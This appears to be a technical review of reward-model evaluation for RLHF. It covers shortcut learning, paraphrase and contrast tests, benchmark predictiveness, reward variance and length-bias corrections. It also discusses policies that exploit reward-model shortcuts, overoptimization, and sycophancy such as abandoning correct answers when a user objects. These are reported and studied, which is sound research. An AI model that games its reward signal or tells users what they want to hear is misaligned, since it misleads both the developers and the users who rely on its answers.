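The math pairs give the clearest evidence of a learned shortcut. In RewardBench, every correct solution has its final answer in a box, and every incorrect solution puts it under a heading. The Skywork model dropped more than 20 points when the two formats were swapped, so it had relied partly on the box, while InternLM2 had not. The code comments were designed to mislead the models. Both models recovered when the two programs carried the same comment, so they had reacted to the word "good" or "bad" rather than to the presence of a comment.

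The results for paraphrases are less certain. A language model rewrote the prompt and both responses, and it may have improved the worse response or weakened the better one. Wu and colleagues checked only a small number of the rewrites by hand. Having people judge a sample of the paraphrased pairs would show whether they are harder to tell apart than the originals. If they are, some of the 16-point drop would be due to the harder pairs rather than a flaw in the reward model.

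Each prompt's scores include their own undetermined constant, so rewording a prompt may raise the scores of all its responses by, say, 2 points without changing their order. An engineer who rewords a prompt should therefore compare the margins between responses instead of raw scores. If only the response changes, its scores before and after can be compared directly. Wu and colleagues found large shifts in raw scores even for some changes that hardly affected accuracy, and they warn that such shifts may make reinforcement learning unstable.

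They also trained a reward model to give similar scores to a response and its paraphrase. For a response with human rating s, the loss was

(score − s)² + α · (score − score of the paraphrase)²

with α = 10. On RewardBench's difficult chat pairs, the average accuracy loss across all the changes fell from 16.6 to 8.7 points. Part of that reduction came from a lower starting point, since accuracy on the original pairs fell from 70.6 to 66.4 percent. Accuracy on the altered pairs rose from 54.1 to 57.7 percent. Oddly, the loss from paraphrases themselves barely changed on these pairs, from 6.6 to 6.4 points, so the penalty mostly helped with changes that the model had not trained on. When each reward model chose the best of 64 responses, a language model judge preferred the choices of the new one, and it still did so in 57 to 58 percent of cases when the two responses differed by at most three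 tokens.

Paraphrases can also help detect memorization. The engineer rewords a sample of training pairs and a sample of held-out pairs in the same way. If accuracy falls from 90 to 75 percent on the training pairs but only from 70 to 67 percent on the held-out pairs, most of the extra drop on the training pairs probably comes from memorized wording.

### Different questions, similar scores

A reward model whose scores barely depend on its input could pass every paraphrase test. The opposite test changes the meaning but keeps most of the words. *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduces such a test, called Contrast Instructions. It pairs similar prompts that need different answers, such as a question about the primary colors in subtractive color models and one about those in additive models. The answer to each prompt serves as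 the wrong answer to the other.

When reward models based on LLaMA-7B scored two answers to the same prompt, as they do in training, they gave the matching answer the higher score only 53.6 percent of the time on average, which is hardly better than guessing. A majority of three people chose the matching answer 82.8 percent of the time. When the task was to pick the prompt that an answer belonged to, the models were right 49.4 percent of the time and people 81.7 percent, but this test is unfair to the models because it compares scores across different prompts.

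The training data may be the reason. Both responses in an ordinary preference pair were written for the same prompt, so a model can often predict which one was preferred without assessing whether it answers the question. Singhal and colleagues experimented with rejected responses taken from other prompts, so that assessing this would help reward models predict the preferred response. Shen and colleagues' models are small and date from 2023, so newer ones may do much better.

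An even simpler test is to remove the question. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, using mathematics reward models trained on solutions labeled correct or incorrect. A Qwen policy wrote 16 solutions to each problem, and the reward model picked one. The table shows the average accuracy of its picks on four benchmarks. Without selection, a single solution was correct 64.4 percent of the time.

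| Reward model | With the question | Without the question | With a question from another problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters | 66.5% | 66.1% | 65.4% |
| Skywork, 7 billion | 67.4% | 67.2% | 64.7% |

Without the question, both models kept most of the benefit of selection. A wrong question reduced that benefit more than a missing one did, so the models were using the question when they had one. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly check whether a solution is consistent with itself and with the question, if there is one. The models may also have reconstructed most of the missing question from the solution, since a worked solution often repeats the problem's numbers and goal.

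The effect was larger with a weaker policy. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters solved 24.8 percent of the problems on its own and 35.2 percent when another reward model picked the best of eight solutions. When that reward model didn't see the question, the result fell to 32.2 percent. This drop is almost a third of the improvement, though Xu and colleagues call it minor. When the reward model saw a wrong question, the result was 24.0 percent, slightly worse than with no selection.

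### The same input to a retrained copy

Retraining a reward model with a different random seed changes its score for every text, and most of that change is meaningless. Huang and colleagues trained their 2.8-billion-parameter reward model with four seeds. Accuracy averaged 66.9 percent, with a standard deviation of only 0.3 percentage points across seeds. The average score had a standard deviation of 2.4 points, because the loss doesn't determine the overall level of the scores. They therefore shift each model's scores so that a set of reference summaries averages zero. Anyone comparing retrained copies should make a similar adjustment or compare how the copies rank responses to the same prompt.

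Differences in ranking are more informative. Eisenstein and colleagues, whose almost equally accurate reward models often disagreed in best-of-N, also tracked disagreement during policy training. Every 2,000 steps, they sampled five summaries per prompt from the policy and measured how similarly the reward models ranked them. The rankings became less alike as training went on, especially when the penalty for drifting from the starting model was weak. The policy was moving toward texts unlike those in the preference data, and the data did not determine how those texts should be scored.

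Reward models built from different pretraining runs disagreed more than reward models that shared a pretraining run and differed only in their later training on preferences. This held from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. Most developers can't afford to pretrain a language model twice, and retraining only the reward model will make its scores look more certain than they are. A practical alternative is to build a second reward model on a different language model, although the two will differ in more than their random seeds.

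The comparison should use fresh responses from the policy as well as held-out preference pairs, since copies whose scores match on familiar pairs may still differ on new text. Even scores that match on both may be wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues give an example in which all the reward models in a group gave a high score to a long reply that didn't answer the request. Retraining on the same data can teach every copy the same preference for length, so their scores match despite the bias.

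## Does a reward model that passes these tests train a good policy?

Held-out accuracy and validation loss measure how a reward model scores responses collected in advance. Best-of-N and reinforcement learning apply the model to new responses, and as reinforcement learning changes the policy, its responses become less like those in the test. In experiments so far, test scores predict the results of best-of-N fairly well and those of policy training less well. They are also more useful for identifying bad reward models than for choosing among decent ones.

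### Early results with small models

The first evidence is now mostly of historical interest because it comes from small models and simulated judges. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) repeated the design of Gao and colleagues with open models. A 7-billion-parameter gold reward model labeled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. The researchers trained five 44-million-parameter reward models on these labels, changing only the random seed, and then ran best-of-N with up to 12,500 responses per prompt. The five validation losses differed slightly but did not predict overoptimization. The reward model with the highest loss was the one that was not overoptimized, while others with lower losses were.

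Five tiny models with similar losses show why a small difference in validation loss is a poor guide. The loss averages over ordinary pairs, whereas the best of 12,500 responses depends on how the model scores the top 0.008 percent. These five models can't show that a large difference in loss is meaningless.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested accuracy instead of loss. They trained ten reward models from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. Each model then took a turn as the true judge of the other nine, which gave 90 combinations. For every combination they computed

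share of the possible gain = (true score after optimizing the imperfect model − starting score) / (true score after optimizing the true judge − starting score)

The correlation between this share and accuracy on RewardBench was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.64 for PPO, so accuracy accounted for a little over half of the variation with best-of-N and about two fifths with PPO. Reward models with similar accuracy sometimes led to very different policies. Random label flips are also a mild kind of error, and a shared shortcut such as length could weaken the relationship further.

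Accuracy would be enough if a score were true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise. Wen and colleagues worked out numerically what accuracy would then imply, and their integral has a simple solution:

real share of an increase in score = sin²(π · (accuracy − 0.5))

At 75 percent accuracy, half of any increase in score would be a real improvement, and at 90 percent accuracy, about nine tenths would be. Not all the measured results followed this curve. When one reward model supplied the true scores, those scores hardly fell as selection became stronger. When another did, they fell for nearly all the imperfect models, including some with similar accuracy. Noise of this kind can't cause that fall.

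In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) reported that moderately accurate reward models train better policies than the most accurate ones. They saved reward models at many points in training, with test accuracies from 49 to 69 percent for relevance, 64 to 77 percent for factuality and 44 to 70 percent for completeness. They then used these reward models to train T5 models, an older family of language models, to answer questions. For all three qualities, the best policy came from a reward model of intermediate accuracy.

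This is weak evidence for a paradox. The finished policies were scored by other reward models with accuracies of 70 to 78 percent, hardly better than the best reward models being tested. When such noisy scores are used to choose the best of many policies, one trained with an intermediate reward model can come first by luck, because there are more intermediate reward models. Chen and colleagues attribute the result to overfitting, but they measured accuracy on test data, where an overfitted model should have done worse.

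### Correct rankings with almost equal scores

A better explanation for why accuracy can mislead came a year later. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, define accuracy as the share of response pairs that the reward model and the true reward put in the same order. This ignores how far apart the scores are. They therefore add a second quantity, the reward variance:

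reward variance = average of (score − average score for the prompt)², over responses sampled from the policy

Suppose a policy writes a weak, a fair and a good answer to some prompt equally often, and almost never anything else. Two reward models score the possible answers as follows:

| Answer | How often the policy writes it | Reward model A | Reward model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | almost never | 0 | 0 |
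| Weak | one time in three | 0.2 | 0.49 |
| Fair | one time in three | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Good | one time in three | 0.8 | 0.51 |
| Brilliant | almost never | 1 | 1 |

Both models order all ten pairs correctly, and their scores cover the same range. But a basic policy update reinforces each answer in proportion to its probability and to how far its score exceeds the average. The good answer is 0.3 above average for A and 0.01 for B, so A reinforces it 30 times as strongly. The reward variance is 0.06 for A and 0.00007 for B.

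Razin and colleagues prove that the time a policy needs to improve by a given amount is at least proportional to

(average reward variance at the start of training)^(−1/3)

A's variance is 900 times B's, so this minimum time is about ten times as long for B. The theorem sets only a minimum, so a high variance doesn't guarantee fast improvement. Best-of-N is unaffected because it uses only the ranking of the answers, so both models would pick the same one. GRPO avoids part of the problem by rescaling rewards within each group, but this also magnifies errors, and an error of 0.01 is enough to change B's ranking.

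To test the argument, the researchers used ArmoRM as the true reward and trained five reward models for a policy with 2.8 billion parameters. The models differed in how many of their training pairs came from the policy itself and how many from UltraFeedback. A sixth, artificial model ranked everything as ArmoRM did but with its scores squeezed together. The table shows three of the five and the artificial one:

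| | All pairs from the policy | Half from the policy | None from the policy | Perfect order, squeezed scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.630 | 0.555 | 0.314 | 0.111 |
| Accuracy on the policy's responses | 66.0% | 64.0% | 58.7% | 100% |
| Accuracy on UltraFeedback | 63.0% | 75.8% | 76.2% | 100% |

The artificial model, which had perfect accuracy but rewards squeezed close together, improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate models did. After one pass through the prompts, the correlation with true improvement was 0.83 for reward variance and −0.51 for accuracy on UltraFeedback. The artificial model contributes to the negative correlation, and accuracy is not harmful in general. Among the five trained models, reward variance and accuracy on the policy's responses rise together, so we can't tell from their results alone which one mattered.

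When a reward model is inaccurate, high variance in its scores can make a policy learn the wrong behavior quickly. In a second experiment with public reward models, the least accurate one had the highest variance for every policy. Training on it raised its scores the most, but true quality did not rise with them.

### What RewardBench 2 predicts

Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2 partly to find out whether a benchmark can predict these outcomes. It has 1,865 prompts in six domains: factuality, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several right answers. About 70 percent of the prompts are unpublished questions from real users, so a reward model is unlikely to have trained on them. The responses come from 20 language models as well as people, because reward models slightly favor text written by the language model they started from.

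Five domains compare one good response with three bad ones. The sixth uses questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". Every right answer should score higher than every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the differences among the right ones.

The researchers first tested 113 reward models with best-of-16 on seven sets of tasks, including mathematics, programming and factual questions. The correlation between benchmark score and average task performance was 0.87. They chose a fairly weak language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, to write the candidates because stronger models got so many answers right that the choice among them showed little about the reward model. This correlation may therefore not hold for a strong policy on easy tasks.

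They then trained the same Tulu model with PPO against 17 reward models. The model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before this training, and a version trained with DPO reached 60.3.

| Reward models | Benchmark score | Result of best-of-16 | Result of PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine built on Tulu, with training prompts like those in PPO | 49.8 to 68.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Three weak ones of the same kind | 42.0, 21.9, 6.1 | 49.8, 39.7, 20.8 | 56.4, 54.2, 38.0 |
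| Two built on Tulu, with other training prompts | 66.7, 65.6 | 50.0, 49.2 | 57.0, 58.5 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 Instruct | 72.9, 71.9, 69.4 | 56.4, 55.7, 54.7 | 54.5, 55.8, 56.4 |

The two results use different sets of tasks, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful. Among the first nine reward models, a 19-point difference on the benchmark made almost no difference to the PPO results. The model trained for three epochs at the highest learning rate had the worst best-of-16 result of the nine, but its PPO policy scored 60.2. The PPO results may look more similar than they are, because Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint of each run, which hides any later decline.

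The reward model with the highest benchmark score barely improved the policy. It was built on Llama 3.1 Instruct, which shares a base model with Tulu but went through different later training. A weaker drift penalty did not close the gap. Reward models built on Llama 3.1 Instruct had the best results in best-of-16, where Tulu wrote every candidate, so they could evidently tell good Tulu responses from bad ones. The problem must lie in the size of the score differences or in how the models scored the responses that emerged during training, but the experiments don't show which. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own language model instead of using the finished reward model.

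### Designing a more predictive benchmark

The choice of test pairs can matter as much as the reward models. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, compared 16 designs for a mathematics benchmark, using 14 public reward models. They first measured how badly each model overoptimizes. As best-of-N selects from more and more responses, one curve follows the true reward and another the reward model's score. The degree of overoptimization is

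γ = area between the two curves / area under the true curve

A γ of zero means that the reward model's score rises exactly as much as the true reward. Measuring it took more than 500,000 scored responses per reward model, so the researchers looked for a cheaper test that predicts it. The table gives the share of the variation in γ that four designs explained for one policy:

| Correct solutions | Incorrect solutions | Share explained |
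|---|---|---|
| Written by people, as in RewardBench | One from an early GPT-4 | 3% |
| The same, rewritten step by step by GPT-4o | One from an early GPT-4 | 18% |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | One from a randomly chosen model | 82% |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | Nine from randomly chosen models | 94% |

The first design failed partly because of length. The human solutions averaged 219 tokens and the machine-written ones averaged 407, so a reward model could do well by preferring short text. Varying the style of a single response helped much less than collecting responses from several models.

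The design that best predicted γ explained 74 percent of the variation in PPO results, while another design explained 83 percent. With only 14 reward models, this difference could be chance, but γ comes from best-of-N, so there is no reason to expect it to match PPO perfectly. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) checks its rankings directly against both best-of-N and PPO, rather than through γ. For judgments that depend on the individual user, it reports a much higher correlation with both than other benchmarks achieve.

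Newer reward models that write out a reason before their verdict can also have nearly equal benchmark scores yet train policies of very different quality. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen3-8B policy against each of two such models, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, whose accuracies differed by at most 0.6 points on each of three benchmarks. Rewards rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving while the performance of the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

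The two reward models differed in how often their reasons for correct verdicts matched a reference explanation, as judged by Gemini-3-Pro. On one benchmark, the reasons didn't match for 59 percent of RRM-32B's correct verdicts and 40 percent of Qwen3-14B's. A mismatch might be correctly preferring a sympathetic reply but giving its bullet points as the reason. This comparison doesn't prove that bad reasons caused the collapse, because the two models also differ in size and training. Gemini also wrote the reference explanations and had the lowest mismatch rate of any model tested, so a low rate may partly reflect reasoning similar to Gemini's.

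### Testing on the policy's own responses

How much harm an error does depends on the policy. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show that some errors even help. Suppose a policy writes a poor answer 45 percent of the time, a fair one 50 percent and an excellent one 5 percent, with true rewards of 0, 0.6 and 1. The average reward is 0.35. In a simplified model of training, the push toward each answer is its probability times its advantage over the average:

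fair: 0.50 · (0.60 − 0.35) = 0.125

excellent: 0.05 · (1 − 0.35) = 0.033

The policy therefore moves mainly toward the fair answer. If the reward model wrongly gives the fair answer a score of 0, the average falls to 0.05. The push toward the fair answer becomes −0.025 and the push toward the excellent one 0.048, so the less accurate reward model trains the policy better. Errors on responses that the policy almost never writes have little effect. Shang and colleagues used this idea to weight ranking errors by the harm they should do. The weighted accuracy usually predicted policy performance better than ordinary accuracy, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

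This is a good reason to test a reward model on the policy's own responses, and an experiment by Razin and colleagues gives another. Of the five reward models, the one trained without any of the policy's responses was the most accurate on UltraFeedback but the least accurate on the policy's responses, so an engineer who tested only on UltraFeedback would have chosen it.

Wen and colleagues found no such clear advantage. Accuracy on the policy's own responses had a rank correlation of 0.64 with best-of-N results, compared with 0.75 for accuracy on the original RewardBench responses. For PPO, the correlations were 0.65 and 0.61. The studies may differ because their reward models had different kinds of errors. Randomly flipped labels probably damage a reward model's judgment of all responses about equally, so the choice of test responses matters little, whereas training on unfamiliar responses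 creates errors that show up only when the test uses the right responses.

A single test before training is not enough, because the policy changes during training. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) compared two rewards with the answer key on all 25,600 responses that the policy wrote in each training run. The better reward tracked true accuracy about twice as closely as the other, and its average never exceeded true accuracy, even as responses grew longer. The policy gained less than this suggests, because neither reward gave a usable signal in many groups of responses, and the better ranking therefore affected only a minority of updates.

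These results suggest an order for the checks, from cheap to expensive:

| Check | When to reject the reward model | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out pairs or a benchmark | It is close to guessing | How the model scores the policy's responses |
| Accuracy and spread of scores on the policy's responses to its training prompts | The order is mostly wrong, or good and bad responses score almost the same | How it scores responses that appear later in training |
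| Best-of-N with increasing N and an independent judge | Quality falls while scores rise | Errors that only many policy updates would find |
| A short training run | Quality falls or stands still while scores rise | What happens in a longer run |

A small spread is a reason to reject a reward model for policy training but not for best-of-N. The third check is close to how best-of-N uses a reward model, so a good result on it is strong evidence that the model will suit that use. It is weaker evidence for reinforcement learning, since the Llama-based reward models of Malik and colleagues excelled at best-of-16 but failed in PPO.

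Only the short training run tests the reward model with the policy, prompts and algorithm that the developer will use. The developer should save checkpoints during the run and have people, or a judge that did not help train the reward model, compare responses from those checkpoints with responses from the starting policy. Some of the compared pairs should be similar in length, because training often makes responses longer and many judges also favor longer responses.

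## Does removing a length preference repair the reward model?

Developers can remove a length preference from the finished scores, the reward model or its training data. Any of these repairs can bring the correlation between length and score close to zero. Whether the reward model then scores answers better depends on whether longer answers had been getting extra points for padding or for useful detail.

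### Subtracting the average score for a given length

The cheapest repair leaves the reward model as it is. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, treat each score as the sum of the response's quality and a bonus that depends only on its length. They estimate the bonus from other responses of similar length and subtract it:

corrected score = score − average score of responses of about the same length

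Here is the calculation for four responses to one prompt:

| Response | Length | Score | Average for that length | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 words | 1.0 | 1.6 | −0.6 |
| B | 100 words | 2.2 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| C | 300 words | 2.4 | 2.7 | −0.3 |
| D | 300 words | 3.0 | 2.7 | 0.3 |

Before the correction, both long responses rank above both short ones. Afterward, B ranks first. In practice, each average comes from many more responses. Correcting 300,000 scores takes about 30 seconds on one processor.

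The method assumes that long responses are no better than short ones on average. If C and D answer the whole question while A and B answer half of it, the correction erases a real difference of 1.1 points. The method also needs enough responses of every length and a bonus that changes gradually with length.

A more refined version fits a line through the scores of responses with similar lengths, giving the closest ones the most weight. This local regression raised the RewardBench results of 33 reward models by an average of 3.11 points, though a few models got worse, by about a point at most. Some of the gain may be specific to the benchmark. Its correct math solutions are much shorter than its incorrect ones, so lowering the scores of long responses helps there whether or not length had inflated them.

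Huang and colleagues also used corrected scores to choose preference pairs for DPO. With FsfairX as the reward model, a Llama 3 policy's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 41.8 to 51.4 percent, and its average response shrank from 2,404 to 1,867 characters. Subtracting a flat 0.001 points per character instead raised the win rate to 50.0 percent, so most of the improvement didn't require estimating the length bonus.

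### A correction that overshoots within prompts

Lamparth and colleagues retested the local regression with best-of-64 on five reward models, fitting it on one set of prompts and applying it to others. On AlpacaEval, the average size of the correlation between length and score across all responses fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-N only compares responses to the same prompt, and among those the average rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116.

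| Reward model | Correlation within prompts, before → after | Win rate of corrected picks over uncorrected ones | Accuracy on GSM8K, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | 0.168 → 0.048 | 50.4% | 32.8% → 32.3% |
| Allen Institute, Llama 3.1 | −0.061 → −0.099 | 48.7% | 71.5% → 67.9% |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 | 0.134 → −0.065 | 50.1% | 68.3% → 68.3% |
| Skywork, Qwen3, 8 billion | 0.065 → −0.138 | 48.2% | 71.9% → 71.3% |
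| Skywork, Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 0.088 → −0.228 | 51.2% | 65.8% → 66.2% |

The likely reason is that the correction pools answers to different prompts. Suppose scores rise by 1 point per 100 words across the whole collection, mostly because questions that need long answers get higher scores. Among answers to the same question, they rise by only 0.2 points per 100 words. Subtracting 1 point per 100 words then penalizes longer answers by 0.8 points for every 100 extra words. On GSM8K, the correction instead strengthened the four newer models' preference for long solutions. That would follow if the long solutions mostly belonged to hard problems with low scores.

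Subtracting each prompt's average length and score before fitting the curve should avoid this. Lamparth and colleagues' results are consistent with this. They estimated a verbosity direction from long and short responses to the same prompt, and projecting it out moved all five within-prompt correlations on AlpacaEval toward zero. The picks of four reward models improved, but the Allen Institute model's new picks won only 46.2 percent of comparisons with its original ones.

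Most of these win rates are close to 50 percent. The researchers used one correction strength for all five models, so tuning it for each model might give better results. Still, a developer who looked only at the drop from 0.316 to 0.037 would have concluded that the repair worked for every model.

### One head for length and one for quality

ODIN, a design from 2024, builds the separation into the reward model. It has two scalar heads instead of one, and during training their outputs add up to the score. An additional loss makes one head follow the length of the response and the other ignore it:

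additional loss = |correlation of quality score and length| − correlation of length score and length

Another term keeps the weights of the two heads from pointing in the same direction. After training, the developer discards the length head and uses only the quality head. If labelers favored some long answers for their length, the length head can account for those choices, so the quality head can learn from the others.

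ODIN relies on correlation to capture the whole influence of length. But if scores rise with length up to a point and then fall, the correlation can be zero, and ODIN would not penalize the pattern.

Zhao and colleagues therefore replace the straight line with a learned curve. They proceed in three stages:

1. They train an ordinary reward model and let it pick up whatever length bias the data contain.
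2. They train a small network that receives only the length of a response and tries to predict the reward model's score.
3. They continue training the reward model on the preference pairs, with a penalty on the correlation between its scores and the small network's predictions. Every eight steps they switch between training the reward model and training the small network, because the curve changes as the bias shrinks.

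The small network can also fit scores that rise and then fall with length, a pattern that ODIN's penalty misses. Zhao and colleagues found that their reward models' scores rose steeply with length among short responses but were nearly flat among long ones. A constant penalty per token can't match that curve. If the bonus is 1 point per 100 tokens among short responses and nothing among long ones, a penalty of 0.5 points per 100 tokens removes half the bias among short responses and creates a new bias against the longest.

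After the repair, the reward models' accuracy on pairs where the longer response won was closer to their accuracy on pairs where it lost. Overall accuracy fell slightly, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to the models no longer using a shortcut that had worked on most of the test pairs. They also report better length-controlled win rates with both DPO and best-of-8. Like ODIN, the method discourages any part of the score that length can predict, and only the ordinary loss on the preference pairs counteracts this.

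### Reweighting the training pairs

When Singhal and colleagues balanced the training data by length, their reward models' accuracy fell by 7 to 9 points. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) keep nearly all the pairs and weight each one based on its measured effect on a benchmark.

The RM-Bench benchmark presents each answer in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. The more elaborate style belongs to the better answer in easy pairs and to the worse answer in hard pairs. A reward model that relies on style therefore does well on the easy pairs and badly on the hard ones.

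The researchers first trained a reward model with 9 billion parameters on 74,508 pairs. They then made many small random changes to its weights, staying close to the trained model, and recorded the loss on every training pair and on each part of RM-Bench. If the loss on a training pair and the loss on the hard benchmark pairs tend to fall together, giving that training pair more weight should improve performance on the hard pairs. The weights come from

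weight of a pair = 1 + α · (score for how well its effects match the target)

where the target asks for a higher loss on easy pairs and a lower loss on normal and hard ones, and α sets the strength. About 5 percent of the weights came out negative. For those pairs, the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected responses. Finally, they trained a new reward model on the reweighted data.

| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
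|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 77.4 |
| Reweighted | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 76.0 |
| Reweighted, separate targets for each subject | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 73.1 |
| Reweighted by length alone (one run) | 46.3% | 66.7% | 72.0% | 64.6 |

The difference in accuracy between easy and hard pairs shrank from 45 to 17 points, so the new reward model relied much less on style. But it did not get better at judging content, since its accuracy on normal pairs, where both answers have the same style, fell by 1.5 points.

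Reweighting by length alone overcorrected. The resulting model did better on hard pairs than on easy ones, which means it had come to prefer the plainer style. Its RewardBench 2 score was 9.4 points lower than that of an ordinary model from the same experiment, while the weights based on measured effects lowered the score by 1.5 points. Wang and colleagues point out that they did not tune the length-only version. Their formula was drastic. It gave a pair a negative weight, which swaps its labels, when the chosen response's length advantage was between about 0.4 and 1 standard deviations above average. Pairs more than one standard deviation from the average in either direction kept a weight of 1. The results rule out this crude version, but a gentler one might do much better.

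The method based on measured effects also did damage. Part of RM-Bench consists of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. The right response is a full answer and the wrong one is a refusal. On the easy pairs of these questions, accuracy fell from 96.3 to 52.2 percent. The researchers traced much of the drop to 2,112 training pairs in which a long answer was preferred to a short refusal. The method had lowered the weights of these pairs to an average of 0.27, and restoring them to 1 raised accuracy to 83.0 percent without reducing the improvement on hard pairs. Setting separate targets for each subject avoided most of the damage, but the RewardBench 2 score then fell by 4.3 points.

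The researchers used RM-Bench both to define the target and to measure the result, and they consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings, so neither benchmark is a fully independent test. Measuring the effects took about 2,000 hours on current graphics processors. The same weights worked on smaller and larger models of the same family, so the measurements can be reused across those models, but the weights improved a Llama model's accuracy on hard pairs by only 2.8 points.

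### Questions that need long answers

A request to explain something to a five-year-old usually calls for more words than a question about what makes garlic spicy. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, argue that a uniform correction fails because it treats such prompts alike. Their reward model has a length head and a quality head, like ODIN, but keeps both and adds a third that processes only the prompt:

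score = quality score + (weight for this prompt) · length score

They trained it on WebGPT and compared it with an ordinary reward model, a reward model trained on length-balanced data, and ODIN. The table shows how often each model was wrong. I calculated the last column from their figures as a simple average, which counts both groups of pairs equally.

| Reward model | Correlation between score and length | Wrong on length-sensitive pairs | Wrong on length-neutral pairs | Overall accuracy | Accuracy with equal influence |
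|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.51 | 19.5% | 64.2% | 62.2% | 58.2% |
| Length-balanced data | −0.11 | 44.3% | 37.2% | 59.1% | 59.2% |
| ODIN | −0.07 | 45.1% | 39.1% | 57.9% | 57.9% |
| Adaptive | −0.02 | 30.5% | 46.6% | 63.2% | 61.5% |

The uniform corrections more than doubled the errors on length-sensitive pairs. The corrected models were about as accurate as the ordinary model when both groups counted equally, so the corrections had mostly moved errors from one group to the other. By the same measure, the adaptive model was about 3 points more accurate than the ordinary one.

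Bu and colleagues sorted the pairs by comparing the lengths of the chosen and rejected responses, not by judging what each prompt required. A model that always preferred the longer response would therefore do well on the length-sensitive pairs without taking the prompt into account. A test on questions from four online forums gives better evidence that the third head works. They lengthened one response in each pair and shortened the other to see how much the verdict depended on length. The adaptive model's reliance on length varied across the forums in a pattern closer to people's.

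The trained policies also performed differently when GPT-4o compared each one with the policy from the ordinary reward model. The adaptive policy won 37 percent of comparisons and lost 28 percent, with the rest tied. ODIN's policy won 28 percent and lost 31 percent, and the policy from balanced data won 25 percent and lost 45 percent. A judge bias toward length would have worked against the adaptive policy, whose responses averaged 228 tokens, compared with 261 for the ordinary one.

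### Can the bias move to another feature?

Lamparth and colleagues argue that a policy that can no longer exploit one shortcut may exploit another, which they call reward bias substitution. This requires a reward model that responds to several surface features, such as length and confident wording, that are correlated with each other and partly informative about quality. Developers miss the problem when they test the repair on responses unlike those the trained policy produces.

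They classify a repair by comparing policies trained with the original and the repaired reward model:

| True quality | Other surface features stay the same | Another surface feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful repair | Improvement with a side effect |
| Stays the same | No visible effect | Substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

They prove that tests on a fixed set of responses can't always tell these outcomes apart, even if the true quality of every response is known. In their example, the score is the sum of length, confidence and quality, and the repair removes length. The three are unrelated in the test responses. In the starting policy's own responses, however, length may go with quality. When all three have a variance of 1 and follow a joint normal distribution, the repair changes the trained policy's average quality by

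−(correlation of length and quality in the starting policy's responses) / λ

where λ is the strength of the drift penalty. A correlation of 0.5 means that quality falls, and one of −0.5 means that it rises, although the test results are identical. The proof establishes that such cases exist, not that they are common. The classification is also broader than the word "substitution" suggests, because it counts a change in either direction. In the proof's own example of harmful substitution, confidence goes down.

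Evidence for this argument comes from the experiment in which a length penalty made a Llama policy overconfident and less accurate. The penalty was 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens, subtracted from a Skywork reward model's scores, and each setting had four runs with different random seeds.

| | Before training | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
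| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on open-ended factual questions | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Correct answers abandoned when the user objects | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

Reward models tend to score hedged answers lower, and hedges add words, so a length penalty further encourages the policy to drop them. With the strongest penalty, the gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 24 to 43 points, but 15 points of that increase came from lower accuracy and only 4 from higher confidence. The experiment did not test whether the higher confidence earned the policy higher scores. The size of the accuracy loss is also uncertain, since the confidence interval for the final accuracy runs from 29 to 52 percent.

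Training without the length penalty lengthened responses by only 12 tokens, while the strongest penalty made them shorter than they were before training. The penalty was not an estimate of the reward model's length bias, so the experiment is better evidence against penalizing length too heavily than against removing a measured bias.

The evidence on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, is mixed. Lamparth and colleagues analyzed 14,375 responses from eight language models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Responses that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter, after accounting for the model and the post, so a length penalty could favor flattery. In the training experiment, though, the share of correct answers that the policy abandoned under pressure did not change significantly. That share was already so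 high in the starting policy that it had little room to rise.

Other features could also replace length as an influence on the reward. An independent audit cited in the paper tested the same Skywork reward model with rewrites that kept the length constant. The model rewarded 10 of 17 features that a language model judge rated unfavorably, including triple spaces between words and an invented quotation from an official.

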